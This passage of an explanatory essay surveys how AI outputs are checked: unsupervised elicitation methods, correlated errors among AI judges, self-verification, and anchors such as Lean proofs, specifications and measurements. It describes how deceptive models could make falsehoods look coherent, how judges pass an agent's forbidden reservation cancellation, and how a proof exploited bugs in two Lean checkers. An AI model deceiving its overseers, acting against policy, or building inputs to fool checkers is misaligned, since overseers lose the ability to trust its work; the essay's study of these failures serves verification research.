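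Later work makes the results look less remarkable. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) found that showing a model a few randomly labeled examples closed 53–93% of the performance gap between no examples and many correctly labeled ones. Examples seem to help partly by showing the model what the task is. A simple method that removed contradictions from the model's predictions and fed them back in as examples closed 83–100% of the gap. Mutual predictability may therefore matter less than it seemed, although feeding predictions back in can also increase it indirectly.

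Shrivastava and colleagues raise three further problems:

- **Leaked answers:** The consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the correct labels to decide which answers had to share a label. One obviously false answer could therefore reveal that others were false.
- **Unstable searches:** When they ran ICM on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. Someone without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop.
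- **Larger training sets:** Going from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points with correct labels. The simple methods without labels mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to near chance. The researchers did not test ICM at this size.

The last result makes sense if these methods mainly bring out knowledge already in the model, whereas training on a large set of correct labels can add new knowledge.

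### Where the outside information enters

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers by how well a model predicts them one after another:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, the order doesn't matter and the sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. Language models only approximate this. ICM uses a closely related score, in which the model predicts each answer from all the others rather than only from the earlier ones.

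The negative of coherence is a description length, the number of bits needed to write down the answers in a code that gives shorter codewords to answers the model expects more. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one with the shortest description. In the four-claim example, the correct labels take 1.1 bits, the myth labels 2.3 and the mixed labels 6.9.

This penalty is useful when somebody knows the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of any set on all the questions differs from its accuracy on those N by at most

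√((2 × description length + log₂(e/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 known answers and δ at 5%, this margin is 15 percentage points for a set that takes 20 bits to describe and 45 points for one that takes 200. A set with a short description is less likely to have matched the known answers by luck.

Their main theorem concerns the set that matches the known answers best after subtracting this margin. It gives a lower bound on that set's accuracy, and the bound is highest when the model's distribution over sets of answers, P, is as close as possible to the source of the correct answers, D. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

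KL(D‖P) = average over D of log₂(D / P)

This is the average number of extra bits needed to describe answers from D in a code designed for P. A pretrained model is a natural choice for P because it has learned from more text than any other available model, though this argument is practical and not part of the proof.

The theorem has serious limits. Qiu and colleagues stress that a better lower bound doesn't guarantee better results in practice, and they haven't compared their penalty with others. The proof also assumes a δ so small that the bound is informative only if the number of known answers is much larger than the description length in bits. Most importantly, the theorem requires known answers, so it doesn't cover consistency alone. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that optimizing coherence without known answers gives nearly the same result when the model has already learned from correct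 examples, but their argument is heuristic, so the best support for consistency alone is still experimental.

Even so, the theory makes it clear that the outside information comes from the model's training. The search uses no labels, but the model learned its probabilities from human text, much of it written by people who knew the facts. This serves as the initial credibility that C. I. Lewis required of witnesses. Qiu and colleagues' version of the requirement is that the correct set of answers has a shorter description than the average set drawn from the model. The model can therefore be wrong about some questions and still correct itself using its answers to others.

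However, meeting this requirement isn't enough for consistency alone to recover the correct answers. Suppose the model in the four-claim example starts out only 30% confident that the source is careful. The correct labels then take 2.3 bits, which is shorter than the average of 2.7, but the myth labels take only 1.1, so the search chooses the myth. The correct labels must take fewer bits than every alternative, not just fewer than the average. Lewis also required that his witnesses had not conferred. Here, all the answers come from one model, so a misconception common in its training text can affect many of them at once.

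In the dosing example, the formula probably appears many times in the model's pretraining data, so this kind of search could well catch a wrong formula or a multiplication error. But the data doesn't include this patient's blood results, so the search can't reveal that the clearance is 5 litres an hour and not 2.5.

Qiu and colleagues also tried coherence optimization on a small Llama model. The model repeatedly rewrote its answers to 100 mathematics problems in light of its other answers, and its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but part of that is luck, and picking the best round requires knowing the correct answers.

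### When another pattern is easier to find

Consistency can only recover a pattern that the model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this by imagining a person who likes poems about the sun. In each pair of poems, the one that mentioned the sun counted as better, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because neither the task description nor the model's idea of a good poem involved the sun.

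Human judgments can also be perfectly consistent and mostly uninformative. Five people read pairs of blog posts and tried to tell which post in each pair a man had written. Their labels contained no contradictions, but were right only 60% of the time on the test posts and 53.8% on a smaller set meant for training. The consistency rule was that if post A is more likely to be the man's, post B can't be, so someone who tossed a coin for each pair would also follow it perfectly.

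An earlier method had already run into this problem. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for knowledge in a model's internal activations. It gives the model a question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to assign each version a probability of being true. If these are p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

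(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for both. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. For one model, an introduction full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of direct questioning from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not hurt CCS. The formula doesn't specify which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever gave the higher accuracy.

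Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula is not specific to knowledge. For any feature that divides the questions into two groups, a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 in one group, and the reverse in the other, gets the best possible score, zero. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews, CCS often learned to detect the added word, and its accuracy at judging whether the review was positive fell to chance. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it learned her opinion instead.

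ICM was partly a response to this criticism, and it clearly outperformed CCS, which scored 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca. But mutual predictability doesn't remove the underlying problem, because the myth labels in the four-claim example are as easy to predict as the correct ones.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran more realistic tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested several methods, including CCS and the method that feeds predictions back in as examples, but not ICM. When the prompt for a mathematics problem mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were accurate, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than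 their accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues also tried detecting malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. This resembles ordinary review, where most of the work is usually fine. Only one method ranked safe commands above malicious ones more than 75% of the time, and it was trained on correct labels from an easier task. The methods' predictions were about as confident for political opinions as for mathematics. The tests used fairly small Llama models that answered without reasoning first, so newer models may do better. But in real use there would be no correct labels to show that a method had failed.

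### If the model has reason to mislead

So far, the models' probabilities have mostly reflected what they learned from text. Suppose instead they came from a system with some reason to mislead, perhaps because training rewarded it for telling people what they want to hear. If it consistently gives higher probabilities to convenient falsehoods, the most coherent set of answers will be false, even if the system doesn't interfere with the search.

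Farquhar and colleagues prove that CCS's consistency condition can't rule this out, because "what the user hopes to hear" also divides questions into two groups. They conjecture that better consistency tests will have the same weakness, since a capable model can represent the beliefs of many kinds of people, and each set of beliefs may be consistent.

There is little experimental evidence on when consistency alone recovers correct answers. Qiu and colleagues compared the coherence of eight models' answers with how highly users rated those models. As the model supplying the probabilities grew larger, the match improved most for pretrained models and least for models trained on human preferences. This suggests that training for approval can weaken the link between coherence and quality, although eight models are few and user ratings are a poor measure of truth. Canavan and colleagues did not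 study models that deliberately interfere. In comments on the LessWrong post *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a researcher who mentored follow-up work said the approach's promise depends on cases where an AI knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

A natural precaution is to take the probabilities from a different model. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related mathematics problems, either honestly or with instructions to write convincing but incorrect solutions. A tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read them one at a time. But when it read related solutions together, predictability increased more for the honest ones. A weak model may therefore be able to detect lies that it can't recognise individually. The test covered only lies written on instruction, and none were written to evade this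 measure.

Qiu and colleagues explain that a deceptive solution has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so it fits badly with solutions to related problems. They suggest that being plausible across many related contexts amounts to telling the truth. This conjecture seems too strong. In another of their experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions in light of one another. The scientific answers drifted into the emotional style, and one described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The researchers chose this experiment because it showed the effect most clearly, and it measured style, not correctness. Still, the answers became more alike without any sign that they were becoming more accurate.

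A lie can also follow a simple rule. If the dosing system halved every patient's clearance, its doses would be consistent with one another, and "half the true value" takes very few bits to describe. A check against the published figures by a separate model might show that the average was too low. The check would be much less likely to reveal the lie if the system halved the clearance of only a few patients.

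## Errors that reviewers share

A hospital that worries about its two reviews could add more reviewers. If nine reviewers each missed 30% of wrong doses and made their mistakes independently, all nine would miss only about one wrong dose in 50,000. But models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes, so the real gain can be far smaller.

### How much a panel of nine is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the gain for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. By that standard, the models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

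Kohli then calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors. It is 1 if they go wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 if their errors coincide only as often as chance would produce. The average over all 36 pairings was 0.391. With n reviewers and an average correlation of r, a formula from survey sampling gives the effective number of independent reviewers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

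The formula comes from the variance of the panel's average error. If each reviewer errs with probability p, independent reviewers have a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is how many independent reviewers would have the same variance. For the nine judges it is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

As the panel grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches a ceiling of 1/r, which is 2.56 here. A panel of five is already equivalent to 1.95 independent judges.

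The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the result only to 72.2%.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Many of these items were hard for people too. Of the 51, 36 were in the third of the items on which people disagreed most, and on 22 no answer had a majority of the human labels. Some of the errors are therefore debatable. But the judges' errors were also correlated on clear items. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. On RewardBench, a test with fixed correct answers in which judges choose the better of two replies, it was 1.99.

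Using models from different developers didn't solve the problem. The three most correlated pairs were all models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the average correlation, to 0.456, and lowered the effective number to 1.94. These models are now old, and newer ones may share fewer errors or more.

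The same correlation would also weaken the two reviews from the earlier example, which each pass 90% of sound work and 30% of unsound work. Two reviewers who each err with probability p both err with probability p² + r p(1 − p), where r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.391, both pass 17% of unsound work, compared with 9% if the reviews were conditionally independent. Work that passes both is then sound with probability 0.83 instead of 0.90.

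### Common causes and hard cases

The ceiling of 1/r limits how much a panel's average can improve. A hospital may care more about the chance that every reviewer misses the same error. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, study this as part of a protocol for grading how independent an audit of an AI agent is. They borrow a model from reliability engineering. With probability g, a common cause, such as a weakness in a base model that the reviewers share, makes all of them miss the error. Otherwise, each reviewer misses it separately with probability q. The probability that all k reviewers miss it is

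g + (1 − g) qᵏ

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves g unchanged. For illustration, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each reviewer misses 10% of errors. They round the effective size of Kohli's panel to two, which implies a correlation of 0.44. These figures give a g of about 0.046, so even an unlimited panel would miss about 4.6% of errors.

But the same figures also fit a model with no common cause. In this model, some errors are harder to notice than others, and reviewers judge each one separately. They miss the same errors because those errors are hard for all of them to notice.

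| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a common cause | All miss, if errors vary in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The last two columns match until the third reviewer, so comparing reviewers in pairs can't show which model is right. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore treat 4.6% as the highest floor the figures allow, not as an estimate.

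Kohli's counts for all nine judges allow a test of the two models. With the panel's average error rate of 32.5% and correlation of 0.391, the common-cause model predicts that all nine judges would be wrong on about 158 items and all right on about 116. The varying-difficulty model predicts about 47 and 288, close to the actual counts of 51 and 290. The test is rough because the judges differed in accuracy and in how closely their errors matched, but it suggests that most of their shared errors came from differences in difficulty between items. All nine could still share a smaller blind spot.

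If errors vary in difficulty, a hospital that orders a further check whenever any reviewer objects will keep catching more errors as its panel grows, though it will also get more false alarms. Enlarging the panel improves a majority vote much less, because most reviewers will miss the hardest errors however many vote. With Kohli's figures, the varying-difficulty model predicts about 72% for a majority vote even with an unlimited panel, roughly what the nine judges achieved.

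### One model in both roles

Developers often have a model check its own answers, which saves them from running a second model. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

The models might have been lenient with all wrong answers, not just their own. To test this, the researchers had each model judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. They adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. A model that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

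Favouritism is unlikely to explain all of this, since the authors' names were hidden. When the models solved a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. An outcome reviewer who works out an answer before seeing the system's can't be swayed by it, but this can't help much if both would misread the image in the same way.

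Repeating the review helped little. The models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, but corrected at most 5.9% of the initially wrong answers in any dataset. Between 67% and 96% ended up wrong and accepted.

A narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues identified a visible detail that would distinguish an accepted answer from a rival answer. A fresh copy of the model then reported on that detail without seeing either answer, and they used its report to decide whether to keep the acceptance. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones. For the 40 mg dose, a hospital could ask a fresh copy for the date next to the clearance of 2.5 instead of asking whether the dose is right. This might reveal that the system used an old reading, provided the copy reads the date correctly.

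### The consistency dilemma

A model that applies the same standard when it writes and when it reviews seems preferable, because otherwise its objections may reflect a change of standard rather than a real error. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this consistency in ten models, using 491 concepts and twelve types of test. In each test, a model wrote something with a required property and then judged whether it had that property. In one, the model had to give a right answer with incomplete reasoning and later recognise that the reasoning was incomplete. The models did so 46% of the time, slightly less than chance.

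The researchers then looked at 215 medical mistakes that physicians had validated. The mistakes came from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025), which simulated conversations between patients and AI doctors and used two AI judges to find errors. Models with greater self-consistency reproduced more of these mistakes, even after adjustment for their scores on medical exam questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, a model whose self-consistency was 0.1 higher had about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

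The analysis covers 440 combinations of model and medical concept, but that overstates how much evidence there is. The association comes almost entirely from differences between models, and the clinical analysis seems to include only nine of the ten, because the researchers dropped Gemini 3 Pro Preview when its developer discontinued access. Several of the nine come from the same companies. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. The coefficient fell from 1.116 to 0.147, well within the range of chance. Leaving out the test on incomplete reasoning made the overall association statistically insignificant.

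With so few models, another difference between them could explain the result. For example, a model that tends to say "yes" will look consistent whenever "yes" is the consistent verdict, and may also reassure patients too quickly. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from this tendency to agree. The choice of cases may also have affected the comparison, because Proniakin and colleagues collected questions that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were getting wrong, and both models were in the study.

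The more consistent models in the study's sample were no safer, which gives developers a good reason not to use self-consistency as a substitute for checking accuracy. The study doesn't show, though, that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes.

### A judge that agrees with itself

A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too low is reliable, because its readings are consistent, but not valid, because they are wrong. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found a similar gap in an AI judge. AI agents handled 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, and GPT-4.1-mini judged each transcript twice. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2%.

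By Im's counts, the judge passed about 96% of conversations. Even a judge that passed 96% at random would agree with itself about 92% of the time, and one that passed everything would agree with the benchmark 53% of the time. The judge passed 98.5% of the conversations that the benchmark passed and 92.3% of those it failed. A pass therefore multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.07, and asking the same judge again would add very little information.

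In one conversation, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, even though the airline's policy did not allow it to. The judge passed the polite transcript. Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations by hand and confirmed 11 forbidden changes of this kind.

| Reviewer | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
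| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The simple rule only checked whether the database changed when the task called for a change and stayed the same when it didn't. It had an unfair advantage, because the benchmark's answer key showed whether a task called for a change. It also misses cases where the task called for a change but the agent made the wrong one. Still, that one fact from the answer key was enough to catch errors that the judges often missed. The policy document made the stronger judge reject nearly everything, which caught the forbidden changes but also threw out most of the correct work.

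The benchmark's scoring was not perfect either. Im estimates that it would match the human labels in 82% of conversations on whether the agent handled the task correctly, compared with 58% for GPT-4.1-mini.

### Whether human reviewers do better

People share errors too. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written independently from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained that this can happen because some inputs are hard for everyone. If human experts also learn from the same textbooks, replacing AI reviewers with people may seem only to exchange one set of shared errors for another.

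Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, replies that human reviewers don't have to be independent of one another to be a good check on a model. They have to miss different cases from the ones the model gets wrong. Let b be the probability that the system makes an error in a given case, and t the probability that the reviewer would miss it. If the two are independent within each case, the probability that an error gets through is

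average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the reviewer is weakest where the system is weakest, and negative if the reviewer is strongest there.

Suppose half of a hospital's patient notes contain an outdated reading and the other half contain an unusual unit. The dosing system makes an error in 50% of the first group and 10% of the second, an average of 30%. Each of the three reviewers below also has an average miss rate of 30%.

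| Reviewer | Would miss with outdated readings | Would miss with unusual units | Cases in which an error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness as the system | 50% | 10% | 13% |
| No particular weakness | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Opposite weakness | 10% | 50% | 5% |

Ten pharmacists whose weakness is the opposite of this system's would make many of the same errors as one another. Each would still be a better check on the system than a reviewer who shares its weakness, but an eleventh pharmacist of the same kind might add little.

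Ghanem proposes measuring shared weaknesses by dividing the rate at which a reviewer misses the system's own errors by the rate at which the reviewer misses independently planted errors. A ratio above 1 suggests a shared weakness. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the ratio may be above 1 only because they were easier to spot.

There is less evidence that people and models have different weaknesses. Ghanem cites experiments in which altered images reliably fooled image classifiers but affected people only under severe time pressure, and then much less. These experiments are some evidence about vision, but they don't show how a pharmacist's errors compare with a dosing system's.

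Kohli estimated that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This comparison favours people because Kohli took the most common human answer as correct, so an item that misled most people would not count as a shared human error. The human estimate also measures how independent people are of one another, but Ghanem's argument depends on how independent they are of the model.

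Combining different models can still help. Ghanem describes a 2026 repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, using 48 programs written by AI coding agents. The programs shared many failures, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous, but taking the majority result of three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. A panel can be worth running even if its effective size is much smaller than the number of models in it, though voting cannot correct a mistake in the specification itself.

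Human reviewers can also lose their independence. In one experiment that Ghanem cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to think their code was secure. Ghanem recommends that reviewers form their own judgment before they see the machine's, which reduced over-reliance in other experiments.

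## Checks on the answer that do not rely on the system's account

However many reviewers a hospital adds, they will all pass the 40 mg dose if they take the clearance from the write-up. A blood test can catch the error because it is an anchor, which means that it meets three conditions:

- **It is credible by itself.** The test distinguishes right doses from wrong ones better than chance, whatever the reviewers think.
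- **It does not derive from either review.** Recalculating the dose from the write-up fails this condition. So does a process reward model that learned from an outcome reviewer's verdicts.
- **The system under review cannot shape it.** A clearance in the patient's record fails this condition if the system entered it there.

Suppose the system gets wrong doses past both reviews as easily as right ones, and that half of the doses that pass are right. If a blood test confirms 95% of right doses and 5% of wrong ones, a confirmed dose is right with probability 0.95. Now suppose the system can alter the laboratory record for one wrong dose in ten. The test then appears to confirm 14.5% of wrong doses, and the probability falls to 0.87.

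Four kinds of check can serve as anchors.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass certifies | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a formal proof | The statement follows from the axioms and definitions | Whether the statement means what people intended |
| Tests from an independent specification | A program and examples of what it should do | The program does the right thing in those examples | All other cases, and whether the specification is right |
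| Measurement or experiment | A sample or an observation | The value of one quantity, within the instrument's error | Whether it is the right sample and the right quantity |
| Later result | What happened after people acted on the answer | The result occurred | Whether the answer caused it |

All four checks concern the answer. Testing whether the stated reasoning produced it requires other experiments, such as changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes.

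### What the Lean checker verifies

Formal proof comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions it uses, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds.

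But the kernel doesn't check whether the statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. A simple Lean version takes a, b and c to be "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, although nobody could prove it.

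A misstatement that is true but weaker than intended is harder to notice, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem, but a reader told that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

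Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Lean's standard mathematics library.

Lean also does not check the proof that people read. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a bad proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When a user asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Lean's check therefore confirmed the claim without detecting the error in the written argument.

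Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in OpenAI's paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the closest Lean version requires five and is proved somewhat differently. They don't say the paper's version is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But anyone who wants to reuse the paper's intermediate results still needs a process review of the paper.

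They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, a problem no algorithm can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

### Errors in an accepted proof

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetries such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. In the twentieth century, about 100 mathematicians completed a list of them, with a proof of about 15,000 pages. A proof of that size depends partly on trust between specialists, and Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat the roles of trust and consensus as part of the proof's history.

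In October 2026 Axiom Math published a Lean-checked version of the whole proof. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and that the project produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy.

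The most substantial error was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that the classification of finite simple groups needs. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Mathematicians therefore had a correct theorem with a flawed proof for forty years, and checking only whether the theorem was true could not have revealed the flaw.

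Axiom found the flaw while translating the published work into Lean. Checking the finished proof in Lean would not have revealed it, because Lean accepts a repaired proof without indicating that the original was faulty, as happened with the polynomial. Axiom is preparing errata with experts whose work the classification depends on.

The formal statement of the classification relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no infinite family. The definitions are in Reservoir's *Tau Ceti*, a library that AI systems write under human direction. The Xena post says its writer has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, and it describes Axiom's proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

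The proof provides some evidence that the definitions are right, so relying on it is not entirely circular. If a mistaken definition left a real simple group off the list, the statement would be false, and nobody could prove it without a bug in the checker. But a definition that was too loose would make the statement easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. Someone therefore still has to check for loose definitions, for instance by proving that each one describes a single group with the right number of elements.

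### Keeping the statement separate from the proof

A project can avoid much of this difficulty if someone other than the system writes the statement first. Comparator, a tool listed in the Lean package index Reservoir, takes one file with the required statement, another with the submitted proof, and a list of permitted axioms. The system can write anything in its own file, but it has to prove the statement from the first file.

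In July 2026, a Lean proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major step in the classification of finite simple groups, passed such a check. According to the proof's page on Reservoir, the theorem's statement came from lean-eval, a community benchmark, and was written independently of the project. Any mistake in the statement therefore did not come from the prover.

The list of axioms matters because a proof can bring in its own assumptions. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* argues that trust in a machine-checked proof depends on which axioms it uses and where unproved outside assumptions enter. Given the axiom "this patient clears 2.5 litres an hour", Lean could certify the 40 mg dose, and every step would be valid whether or not the axiom was true.

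### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, although it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's chief architect, explains that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug there. Nanoda's bug already had a fix, and Lean's developers had one for the kernel an hour after they received the report.

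Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, objected that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore seems well worth running, as long as both are up to date. But the Collatz proof exploited both bugs together. Two checkers with different bugs protect much less against a proof built to pass both, much as two separate reviews protect less against a system that keeps trying until it passes them.

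Lean now comes with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, that has a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under close supervision by the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. The proof also assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, and compiler bugs could still affect con-leche. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to produce a version in another language, with a proof that it follows the same checking method.

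*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

### Testing code against a specification

Most software has no formal proof, but developers can run it and compare what it does with a specification, a statement of what it should do. Zietsman (2026) argued that this comparison matters more than adding different AI reviewers. A reviewer that sees only the code can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it does what its users need. Reviewers from other companies may make different mistakes, but they also lack information about what users need. A specification gives them something other than the code itself to check the code against.

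In one of Zietsman's experiments, four AI reviewers each read five short programs five times. Every program contained one planted error that broke a rule from a specialised field.

One program swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30 instead of the reverse. Gemini noticed in all five readings, but the other three reviewers never did. Claude asserted each time that the swapped figures were the official rule. Another program allowed a code for the external cause of an injury to be a patient's main diagnosis, which the coding guidelines forbid. None of the four reviewers caught that error in 20 readings. At least one reviewer caught each of the other three errors every time.

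A team that investigated every objection would have found four of the five errors, one of them only because Gemini was on the panel. Tests based on the actual rules caught all five. But Zietsman had aimed those tests at the planted errors, so the result doesn't show how many errors ordinary specifications would catch.

"Eliminates circularity" is also a little too strong. A specification helps only if it isn't derived from the code. Zietsman cites studies in which AI drafted specifications from written requirements and saved developers considerable time. If the system that writes the code also drafts the specification, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. Someone then has to check the draft against the original requirements, such as the aviation rules. Zietsman also acknowledges that when a specification is wrong, testing will confirm the wrong behaviour.

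*Verifying AI-Written Code with Independent Checks* (2026) gives a small example of keeping the expected result independent of the programs being tested. Each program should read a group of two tags and then a group of one, and keep each group as a list. The author wrote down the correct output before comparing any programs, then gave two programs the same error, which turned each group into a single piece of text. Their outputs matched each other, but both failed the test. Both would have passed if he had replaced the expected output with theirs.

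### Measurements and later results

Reviewers can use a measurement to correct an input as well as to reject an answer. The blood concentration that shows the 40 mg dose is too low also lets them calculate the patient's true clearance, and from that the right dose. But staff can put the wrong name on a sample, or take blood soon after a dose, when the concentration is above its average. The measurement also can't show that 2 mg per litre is the right target for this patient.

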